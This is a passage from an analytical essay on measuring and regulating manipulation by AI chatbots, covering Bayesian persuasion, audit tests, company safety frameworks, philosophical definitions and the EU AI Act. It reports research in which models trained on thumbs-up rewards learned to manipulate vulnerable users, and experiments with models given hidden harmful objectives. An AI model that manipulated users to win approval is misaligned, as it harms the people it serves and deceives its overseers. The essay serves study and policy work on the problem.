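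The attention argument applies mainly to persuaders who have to interrupt people. A user opens a chat assistant herself, often several times a day, and already wants to read its answers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Where people seek out the AI, an experiment with willing participants may be fairly realistic. However, someone who opens an assistant for a recipe may not want to talk about road charges.

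A standard test would still be of little use if it ranked products in the wrong order. Fuel tests are useful because a car that burns less in the test usually burns less on the road. If a plain chatbot scores low with strangers but strongly influences users who have trusted it for a year, a cap based on the test would restrict the wrong product.

### Sixty convictions and no change in average belief

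*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a prosecutor example in which average belief is the wrong thing to measure, even though everyone can measure beliefs perfectly and the person being persuaded, a judge, is fully rational. The judge wants to convict the defendant if he is guilty and acquit him if he is innocent. She convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before any evidence she puts it at 0.3, which is correct. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

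With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate test. His best design gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The test says "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent ones. The judge therefore sees 60 such results and knows that half of them are correct. The probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, just enough to convict. For the other 40 defendants the test says "innocent", and it is always right, so her belief falls to 0. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. Her average belief is

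0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

which is where it started.

| Per 100 defendants | No investigation | Full truth | Prosecutor's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in guilt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Convictions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Average size of the change in belief | 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The average change in the judge's belief would be zero under the prosecutor's design. This average also would not show that the judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she is right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without it. The average change would also be zero if the investigation revealed the full truth, because a rational person's beliefs, averaged over everything the evidence might show, must equal the belief she started with. This is an average over many cases, so an experiment on a single issue can still find that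 everyone's belief shifts in the same direction.

Measuring the size of each change in belief, regardless of direction, detects the influence but ranks it badly. Under the prosecutor's design, 60 beliefs rise by 0.2 and 40 fall by 0.3, an average change of 0.24. Under the full truth, 30 rise by 0.7 and 70 fall by 0.3, an average of 0.42. A cap of 0.3 on the average change would therefore allow the prosecutor's design, which convicts 30 innocent people, and forbid telling the full truth, which convicts no innocent people.

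A natural reply is to count decisions instead of beliefs, as a quota does. If the judge may convict only 30 defendants in 100, the prosecutor can't gain convictions by making the test less informative. But this prosecutor cares only about convictions, so a quota gives him no reason to help the judge find the right 30. Quotas work better in Bergemann and colleagues' model because the sender partly shares the receiver's goals.

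Supporters of budgets could use the model to set a limit. Conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can get at most one innocent defendant convicted for each guilty one. When the starting probability is below 0.5, the conviction rate therefore can't exceed twice that probability. With a starting probability of 0.1, the prosecutor could get at most 20 convictions in 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor a larger gain than the best investigation in their model. A regulator who knew people's starting beliefs and the point at which they act could therefore calculate the most that a persuader could achieve with rational people.

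The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's starting belief. If it is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same test result raises it only to about 0.44, and the judge never convicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. An AI assistant that remembers months of conversations may know its user's starting beliefs fairly well. The calculated limit also fails for people who don't notice that someone has selected the evidence, the people a budget would most need to protect.

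### What a defender of budgets must show

The defender has to give up on a meter for each user and a single unit for all influence. A narrower proposal could survive, such as a rule that out of every 100 users who would otherwise vote against the road charge, the chatbot may cause no more than three to vote for it. This rule specifies a decision, a group of people and a comparison. The company could estimate the number by switching off the chatbot's answers about the charge for randomly selected ordinary users, and it could report a range where the data don't give a single figure.

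The defender would then need evidence that pre-release tests predict this number in ordinary use, or at least rank riskier products above safer ones. The cap would also have to reduce harm, not just movement. In the courtroom example, 30 defendants are guilty, so any more than 30 convictions must include innocent people, but there is no such figure for how many residents should support a charge on cars.

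## The view that manipulation can be defined by measurable features

If a cap counted only manipulation, a system's honest correction of a patient's mistake would not count toward it. Enforcing such a cap would require two inspectors who read the same conversation to agree on whether it was manipulative. Some researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, hope to achieve this agreement by replacing the moral question with a list of features that someone can check.

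### Sorting persuasion by how it works

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies an AI's output by how it persuades, regardless of the result. It defines rational persuasion much as above but is more specific about manipulation, which it defines as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. It counts deception, which creates a false belief, as one kind of manipulation.

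They focus on the process partly because results depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer often doesn't know which of them is reading, but can tell whether the model invented a statistic. Results also have many other causes, so they are hard to trace to a conversation.

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by how likely each is to damage a person's decision-making.

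| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, making people doubt their own sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Speaking as "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, politeness, mirroring | Intermediate |
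| Alteration of the choice environment | Default options, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to someone's views or personality | Lower |

A feature on this list does not prove manipulation. Politeness is included because it builds trust, which helps both honest and dishonest persuaders. Personalisation ranks lowest because it can mean giving people reasons that matter to them, such as telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is fast, though it can also help a fearmonger find anxious people.

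A program can check part of the definition by searching a transcript for threats or invented statistics, but deciding whether they damaged someone's autonomy requires a moral judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client good scientific reasons to exercise and also shames him about his body.

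Micah Carroll, lead author of the studies of changing preferences described earlier, and his colleagues proposed characterising manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates a systematic pattern from an accident without assuming that the system thinks like a human. Covertness concerns how far the influence is hidden from the person, and harm concerns its effect on them. An auditor using these axes would examine the system's training and its users as well as the text.

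### Tests of the message and the system

The mechanisms and axes suggest six tests that an auditor could run. Suppose a pension company's chatbot recommends the company's own fund.

The simplest test is whether the AI's claims are true. An auditor would check each factual claim and report the share that are false. This catches invented figures, fake credentials and chatbots that pose as humans, but it misses true facts that give a one-sided picture. The pension chatbot might correctly say that the fund's investments have grown by 6 per cent a year, but leave out an annual charge that cuts the customer's return to 4 per cent. Over thirty years, £10,000 grows to about £57,000 at 6 per cent and about £32,000 at 4 per cent. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list, but an auditor can detect it only by knowing which missing facts matter.

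Another test is whether the effect persists after disclosure. An auditor would tell one random group of customers about the chatbot's aim and methods, tell another group nothing, and compare how much the chatbot influenced each group. In a similar experiment, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the chat. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

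The model had a harmful objective in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether such warnings would also weaken honest advice. They might, since even a general warning about AI persuasion makes people harder to persuade. The test also misses manipulation that works without being hidden, as with the shopper who noticed the flattery and still bought the coat. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour. For similar reasons, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average but warns that relying on it can backfire.

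An auditor could also test whether the effect depends on the quality of the arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The auditor could have the chatbot give strong reasons to one group and weak reasons to another, in the same friendly tone. If the strong reasons move people ten points and the weak ones move them nine, most of the effect comes from something other than the quality of the reasons. This test can expose flattery and emotional pressure even when every claim is true. But it would also flag a trusted pharmacist whose customers take the right dose whether she explains it well or badly, because they sensibly rely on her training rather than judging her arguments.

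An auditor can apply the reward test without measuring anyone's beliefs, by looking for the incentive in the developer's training records. The models mentioned earlier, which learned to manipulate a few users, were rewarded when users gave a thumbs-up. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of a user whose meth addiction appeared in the model's memory. The manipulation was very rare, so an auditor reading a random sample of transcripts could easily have missed it, but the incentive was visible in the training set-up.

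The wording of the reward test matters because nobody had rewarded those models specifically for changing beliefs. The auditor has to ask whether influencing the user would increase the reward, whatever the reward is officially for. With this wording, the test also flags a good maths tutor that earns a reward when pupils stop making a mistake.

### Tests of what happens to the person

A pension customer can say in advance what she wants, such as a large pension at moderate risk. An auditor could then test whether the chatbot's customers end up worse off, by their own standards, than a control group. This test would detect the hidden charge even if the messages were truthful. Harm is also a criterion in the European Union's AI Act, which, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant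 harm.

The pension customers' results may not be known for thirty years, which is too late to protect them. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues use low-stakes substitutes. The test also fails to identify manipulation that helps people. Suppose a smoker has wanted to quit for years, and a health chatbot frightens her into it with an invented story about a dead patient. She is better off by her own standards, but the chatbot still deceived her.

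The last test is whether people endorse the change later. An auditor would explain to customers how the chatbot had influenced them and ask whether they were content with it. A customer who learned about the charge would probably object, but Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would not.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, so the test doesn't rely on Bob's opinion after his conversion. An auditor might approximate these conditions by giving a random group of customers both sides of the case and a week to think, then comparing their choices with those of the chatbot's customers. This would probably identify the pension chatbot as manipulative even if its customers never learned about the charge. The definition still doesn't count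 the invented story as manipulative, because the lie led the smoker to a choice she would have endorsed anyway.

### Combining the tests

The tests make different mistakes, so a supporter of this view can use them together. The table shows the results of all six tests for four of the cases above, assuming that the pension and health chatbots earn a reward when they succeed, that the pharmacist doesn't, and that the pension customer eventually learns about the charge.

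| Sign of manipulation | Pension chatbot | Invented story | Pharmacist | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | No | Yes | No | No |
| Effect shrinks after disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Effect doesn't depend on argument quality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence increases the reward | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person ends up worse off | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person objects later | Yes | No | No | No |
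| Total signs | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who investigated every case with at least two signs would catch both manipulative chatbots without flagging the pharmacist or the tutor. The rule would still be wrong in some cases. A charity's chatbot might tell the truth, earn a reward for each donation and rely on donors' well-founded trust in the charity. It would show two signs without manipulating anyone. Counting signs also gives a lie the same weight as a sales commission, and someone has to judge whether that weighting is right.

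### What the companies have adopted

Google DeepMind has turned the idea into a threshold for its most advanced models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the company had added "harmful manipulation" to the risks it tracks. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it meets three conditions:

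- it has manipulative capabilities that let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior",
- it can do so in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people,
- the result could reasonably be additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company tests whether the model is approaching the threshold. A result above a preset alert level leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model reaches the threshold, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release.

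The company labels the threshold "exploratory" and gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe". It also places the threshold under misuse, meaning harm caused by people who exploit the model, so the threshold does not clearly cover a model that learned to manipulate users to get a thumbs-up.

Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which involved 10,101 people and conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, and separately measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes that good arguments produced, so it isn't enough on its own to identify manipulation.

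OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. Under the first version, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the "Critical" level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes persuasion neither among the risks the company tracks nor among those it marks for further research.

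OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harms must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow change in public opinion could fail these criteria even if researchers could measure it perfectly.

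Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework on 1 September and links to its April 2025 update.

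OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, does list harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its examples are election interference and influence operations. The framework sets three levels of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing models beforehand.

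OpenAI has a point about influence operations, because one operation may use hundreds of accounts, and a test of single conversations won't show how the accounts work together. But monitoring finds manipulation only after it has reached people, and the company still has to decide what its monitors should look for.

### Why an imperfect test may be good enough

Drink-driving laws show how an imperfect measure can still protect people. Some drivers are dangerous below the legal alcohol limit and others drive safely above it, but police can measure alcohol at the roadside and drivers know the rule in advance. A law that banned only "impaired judgment" would target the danger more directly but be harder to enforce.

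A manipulation test could be useful in the same way, even if it were too inaccurate to judge individual conversations. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of manipulative conversations and 10 per cent of honest ones, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 conversations from each of two chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations | 100 | 500 |
| Manipulative conversations flagged | 70 | 350 |
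| Honest conversations flagged | 990 | 950 |
| Total flagged | 1,060 | 1,300 |

Only about one in fifteen of chatbot A's flagged conversations is manipulative, so punishing the company for any one of them would be unfair. But the gap of 240 between the two chatbots' totals is far larger than chance would normally produce, so the auditor can tell that chatbot B is worse. A panel of ethicists might judge each conversation more accurately, but it couldn't read 20,000 of them before every release, and a company couldn't easily predict the panel's verdicts.

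The comparison works only if the test makes mistakes at the same rate for both chatbots. A company could train its chatbot to avoid whatever the test detects while still manipulating people in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed, which is some reason to doubt that counting cues is enough. Supporters can answer that auditors can keep some tests secret and compare the results with what happens to users. When a manipulative chatbot passes, the auditors can add a test for what they missed and run it on every stored conversation.

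## The view that the line needs moral judgment

Auditors must be able to recognise manipulation without their existing tests before they can add a test for the kinds those tests missed. On one view, recognising it requires a judgment about how people ought to influence each other, which no experiment can supply.

The argument for moral judgment is that deciding what counts as manipulation already involves values. One can accept this without defining manipulation as wrongful influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) reports that such definitions are unpopular among philosophers, partly because manipulation can be justified, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The entry treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. If the argument for moral judgment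 is right, auditors who leave the second question to others still rely on values when they answer the first.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In one of their examples, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late in summer. If she points out that customers shop later on long evenings, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading the team. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, but they still know why they are staying. If she makes the same threat without the power to carry it out, she is manipulating them, because they no longer understand what is influencing them.

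On this view, a good result doesn't make hidden influence acceptable. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will see them, they are manipulating him, even though the articles are true and he agrees that he shouldn't drink. Openly parading martinis in front of him would be temptation, not manipulation.

Nobody is aware of everything that affects a choice, so this definition needs a test for when an influence is hidden. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. For example, smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to put the picture there to get people to drink instead, the influence would be hidden.

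Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also happen in the open. In one of his examples, a marketing expert who has no plans for children sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but starts to have doubts anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether it happens depends on how alert the victim is. Governments might then try to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

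On Klenk's own account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason to do so. For example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York might keep telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He is manipulating her if he chose those words only because they would keep her at home, even if his aim is obvious. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan carefully.

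Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from ideals for a person's state of mind. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from one of these ideals. In one example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some disappointment is natural, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her.

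This account covers open manipulation too. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks until she agrees to Chinese food. He hides nothing, but he is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

Noggle concedes that there may be no objective standard for which facts are relevant or how angry someone should be. He therefore uses the influencer's own standard, so Paul's attempt to make Peter angry is manipulative only if Paul himself thinks the anger would be out of place. By this standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle condemns him on other grounds.

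In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect. By this definition, an advert too brief to notice is manipulative, a sign warning drivers about deer isn't, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is a borderline case. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" undefined.

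People also make many good choices without much reflection, such as picking a food they like. Sunstein admits that someone could manipulate these choices too, for example with vivid pictures, and credits the philosopher Anne Barnhill with the point. In a reply, Barnhill (2016) questioned whether insufficient reflection is the right test of manipulation.

### Manipulating someone with good reasons

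Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that a persuader who sticks to sound arguments can still be manipulating someone, though these accounts might suggest otherwise.

He first argues that manipulation does not always bypass a person's reasoning. For example, a politician who doubts that God exists manipulates religious voters by quoting Scripture to win their support. His plan works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he is like them.

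Gorin argues against the view that manipulation has to damage reasoning, using the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias and Jacques reasoned consistently from what he believed, but James still seems to have manipulated him.

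One could object that James exploited a mistake, since a life without God may be well worth living. Gorin therefore adds a case that doesn't depend on any mistake. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and true information to gain her trust. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin says he was manipulating her all along, even though every reason he gave her was a good one. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and good reasons are sometimes the most effective.

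The friend's case is less decisive than Gorin suggests. Someone could say the man was only preparing to manipulate her, and that the manipulation would have begun with the lie. Gorin answers that if she later read about the plan in the man's journal, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her for two months. That is plausible, but it relies on the reader sharing the intuition.

The table applies the four definitions to this case and three others. Its entries rest on the assumptions that the martini drinker's friends chose the articles for the facts in them, that people who sulk never care whether sulking gives anyone a reason, and that the man planning the lie would have used bad arguments if they had worked as well. The entry for the planned lie follows Gorin, who treats the lie as a counterexample to Noggle's account.

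| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Away from ideals (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends quietly post true articles about alcohol | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hansel sulks, knowing it is Gretel's turn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child sulks, sincerely believing her wishes matter most | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man gives sound advice to prepare for a lie | Yes | No | No | Yes |

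No two definitions give the same set of answers. More data about these people wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the definitions differ on which facts matter.

A chatbot is easier to investigate than the man in Gorin's example, because an auditor can run it again with different facts. If a pension chatbot gives good reasons for a fund only because good reasons sell it, it will probably give bad reasons when the fund is poor. The auditor could invent a hundred funds, half of them unsuitable for the customer, and see whether the chatbot's advice changes, but she would first have to decide which funds are unsuitable.

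### Why measurement can't choose the standard

The argument for moral judgment has four steps:

1. Every account of manipulation compares an influence with some standard.
2. Measurement can show whether an influence meets a standard that someone has already chosen.
3. Measurement can't show which standard to choose.
4. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a message is manipulative.

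The standard is easiest to see in Sunstein's definition, which counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's reflection. Susser and colleagues point out that how much reflection is "sufficient" is a question about values. They add that this seems to make justified manipulation impossible. If police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, the definition would imply that they engaged his reflection sufficiently and so didn't manipulate him. Sunstein answers in his 2015 paper that "sufficiently" refers only to the amount of reflection, not to whether the trick is justified. That removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough.

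Susser and colleagues also need a standard. They say that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly meddling in their decisions. Because it is often hard to tell whether attempted manipulation succeeded, they focus on practices that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. An auditor could survey people's assumptions and expectations, but the results can't show which assumptions people are entitled to make.

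The third step is the most important, and an example with invented sales figures shows why it is plausible. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. An insurer's chatbot can truthfully give either figure. Suppose an experiment finds that 20 in 100 customers buy insurance when given the yearly figure, and 45 in 100 when given the thirty-year figure. This result shows that the choice of figure strongly affects sales, but not whether the yearly figure makes people too relaxed or the thirty-year figure makes them too worried.

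The chatbot could give both figures, but it would have to put one first. Some defenders of such framing say that if an influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters with the example of a man going to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

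Two messages with equal effects can therefore differ morally, even if they use the same words. Suppose two insurers both give the thirty-year figure and sell the same number of policies. One insurer's staff chose it because they think people underestimate long-term risks. The other's staff think it exaggerates the danger but know it sells policies. On Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, only the second insurer is manipulating its customers. An auditor might discover the difference in the companies' emails, but not by measuring the effect on customers. She would also need to decide whether motives should count.

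That decision is harder when an AI system chooses the message. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase a behaviour such as buying a product. It could end up with designs that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires intent, so on their view the algorithm by itself may not be manipulating anyone. Others don't require intent, or blame designers who took too little care. Noggle's account is also hard to apply, because the algorithm may have no view about which emotions are appropriate. An auditor would have to use the developer's standard, the user's or the public's, and these may differ.

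Klenk's account might avoid the need for moral judgment. He says it identifies manipulation by whether someone cared about showing reasons, which is a fact about that person. For an AI system, an auditor could check whether training rewarded it for showing people reasons or only for getting results. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom the Stanford entry quotes, thinks words like "manipulation" should refer to objective facts of this kind, so that moral arguments can start from them.

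But Klenk's definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. Parents often get small children to do things by whatever method works, because the children can't yet grasp the reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. A regulator who adopted his definition would therefore still have to make a moral judgment about which manipulation to forbid.

The argument is weakest for plain lies, because almost everyone agrees that beliefs should be true. People agree much less about which true facts a chatbot should mention or how much fear a risk deserves.

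Some philosophers doubt that a single standard could cover every case. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, Cohen thinks there is no sharp boundary, and that influences can be more or less like clear cases of manipulation depending on features such as whether they are hidden and whether they use psychological weaknesses. This is close to counting signs of manipulation and has the same problem of how to weigh them.

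### Workable thresholds for contested values

The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't rule out a measurable rule, since medicine and safety law set numerical limits without one. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, so no measurement shows where high blood pressure begins. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered their threshold from 140/90 to 130/80, and millions more people had the condition without any change in their health. European cardiologists kept 140/90 the following year. Scotland cut its drink-drive limit in 2014 from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept its limit at 80.

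In each case, a committee or parliament judged how much risk to accept. Nurses and police officers then only had to take a measurement. Sunstein now defends a similar approach to manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says that AI, algorithms and social media create a particular capacity to manipulate people, for instance into spending hours on a platform. The Stanford entry reports that his 2025 book proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the law.

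This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral judgment has to be made afresh for each conversation. Legislators can make the judgment once, in public, before anyone is accused. But it doesn't refute the argument, because the measurements didn't determine Scotland's limit or England's.

Setting a threshold for manipulation is also harder in one respect, because there is no equally accepted harm to count. Almost everyone agrees that strokes and road deaths are bad, so officials can compare two limits by counting them. Manipulation can be wrong even when it helps. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have done the right thing, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. According to the entry, few if any people defend the view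 that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. If part of the wrong is a lack of respect, counting injuries and losses can't show whether a threshold is too strict or too lenient.

Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with manipulation that does serious harm. In a 2015 paper, Sunstein says the law rarely polices manipulation as such, because manipulation comes in many degrees and regulating it could threaten free markets and free speech. He thinks the case for a legal response is stronger when manipulators are more selfish and better at bypassing deliberation.

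### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. In the text adopted in 2024, the ban has four main elements: a manipulative technique, a material distortion of behaviour, an impaired ability to decide, and significant harm.

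To see what an auditor could measure, suppose a lender's AI assistant tells customers that a loan offer will expire in ten minutes. The lender tests the message by showing it to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and leaving it out for another 1,000 (all figures are invented).

The Act covers subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. If the offer doesn't expire after ten minutes, the lender's records will show that the message is false. But if the lender does withdraw the offer then, just to rush people, the message is true, and someone has to judge whether the deadline is a manipulative technique.

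Lawmakers have to settle questions on which philosophers disagree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at AI practices that subtly manipulate people without their noticing, much as in the hidden-influence account. But it also explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, and Susser and colleagues would not call such cases manipulation. The ban reaches them because the Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

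An experiment can measure the distortion. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 customers who see the deadline take the loan, compared with 70 of the 1,000 who don't see it. The deadline raises borrowing by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.4 to 7.6. The Act requires that the technique cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The experiment is good evidence that this happened to about 50 of the 1,000 customers who saw the deadline. Whether that is a "material" distortion is a matter of judgment.

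The distortion must also come from "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. The lender could ask customers what the loan will cost in total. Suppose 70 per cent answer correctly when they haven't seen the deadline, but only 50 per cent when they have. That measures one kind of understanding, but someone still has to decide whether an informed decision also requires comparing other lenders, and whether a fall of 20 percentage points is appreciable. This is much the same problem as deciding what is "sufficient" in Sunstein's definition. The requirement may also exclude Klenk's marketing expert, who fully understood the baby adverts.

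The last element is significant harm, which the technique must cause or be reasonably likely to cause. If each additional loan leaves the borrower €400 worse off, the deadline costs people about €20,000 for every 1,000 customers who see it. The lender can calculate this loss but not whether €400 is significant, since it may be trivial for one household and a month's food for another. Requiring harm is also a moral choice. It means the ban doesn't cover the invented story that frightened a smoker into quitting, unless the story did her significant harm.

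The European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* on 4 February 2025 to help companies and regulators apply the prohibitions. The guidelines are well over 100 pages long, but *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes them as non-binding. The ban itself gives no figures for "material", "appreciably" or "significant". A lender could therefore run a perfect experiment on its deadline and still not know whether the deadline is legal.

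## How far conversations with AI move people, and why

Several large experiments have measured how far AI systems move people's opinions and which features of the systems are responsible, though no experiment can decide when a change in behaviour becomes "material". Anyone designing a budget needs to know the causes of the effect as well as its size, because a cap on something countable, such as the length of a chatbot's replies, would help only if length makes them more persuasive.

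### Training and instructions matter more than size

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Their total of 76,977 participants counts responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. In the experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

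The table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
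| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

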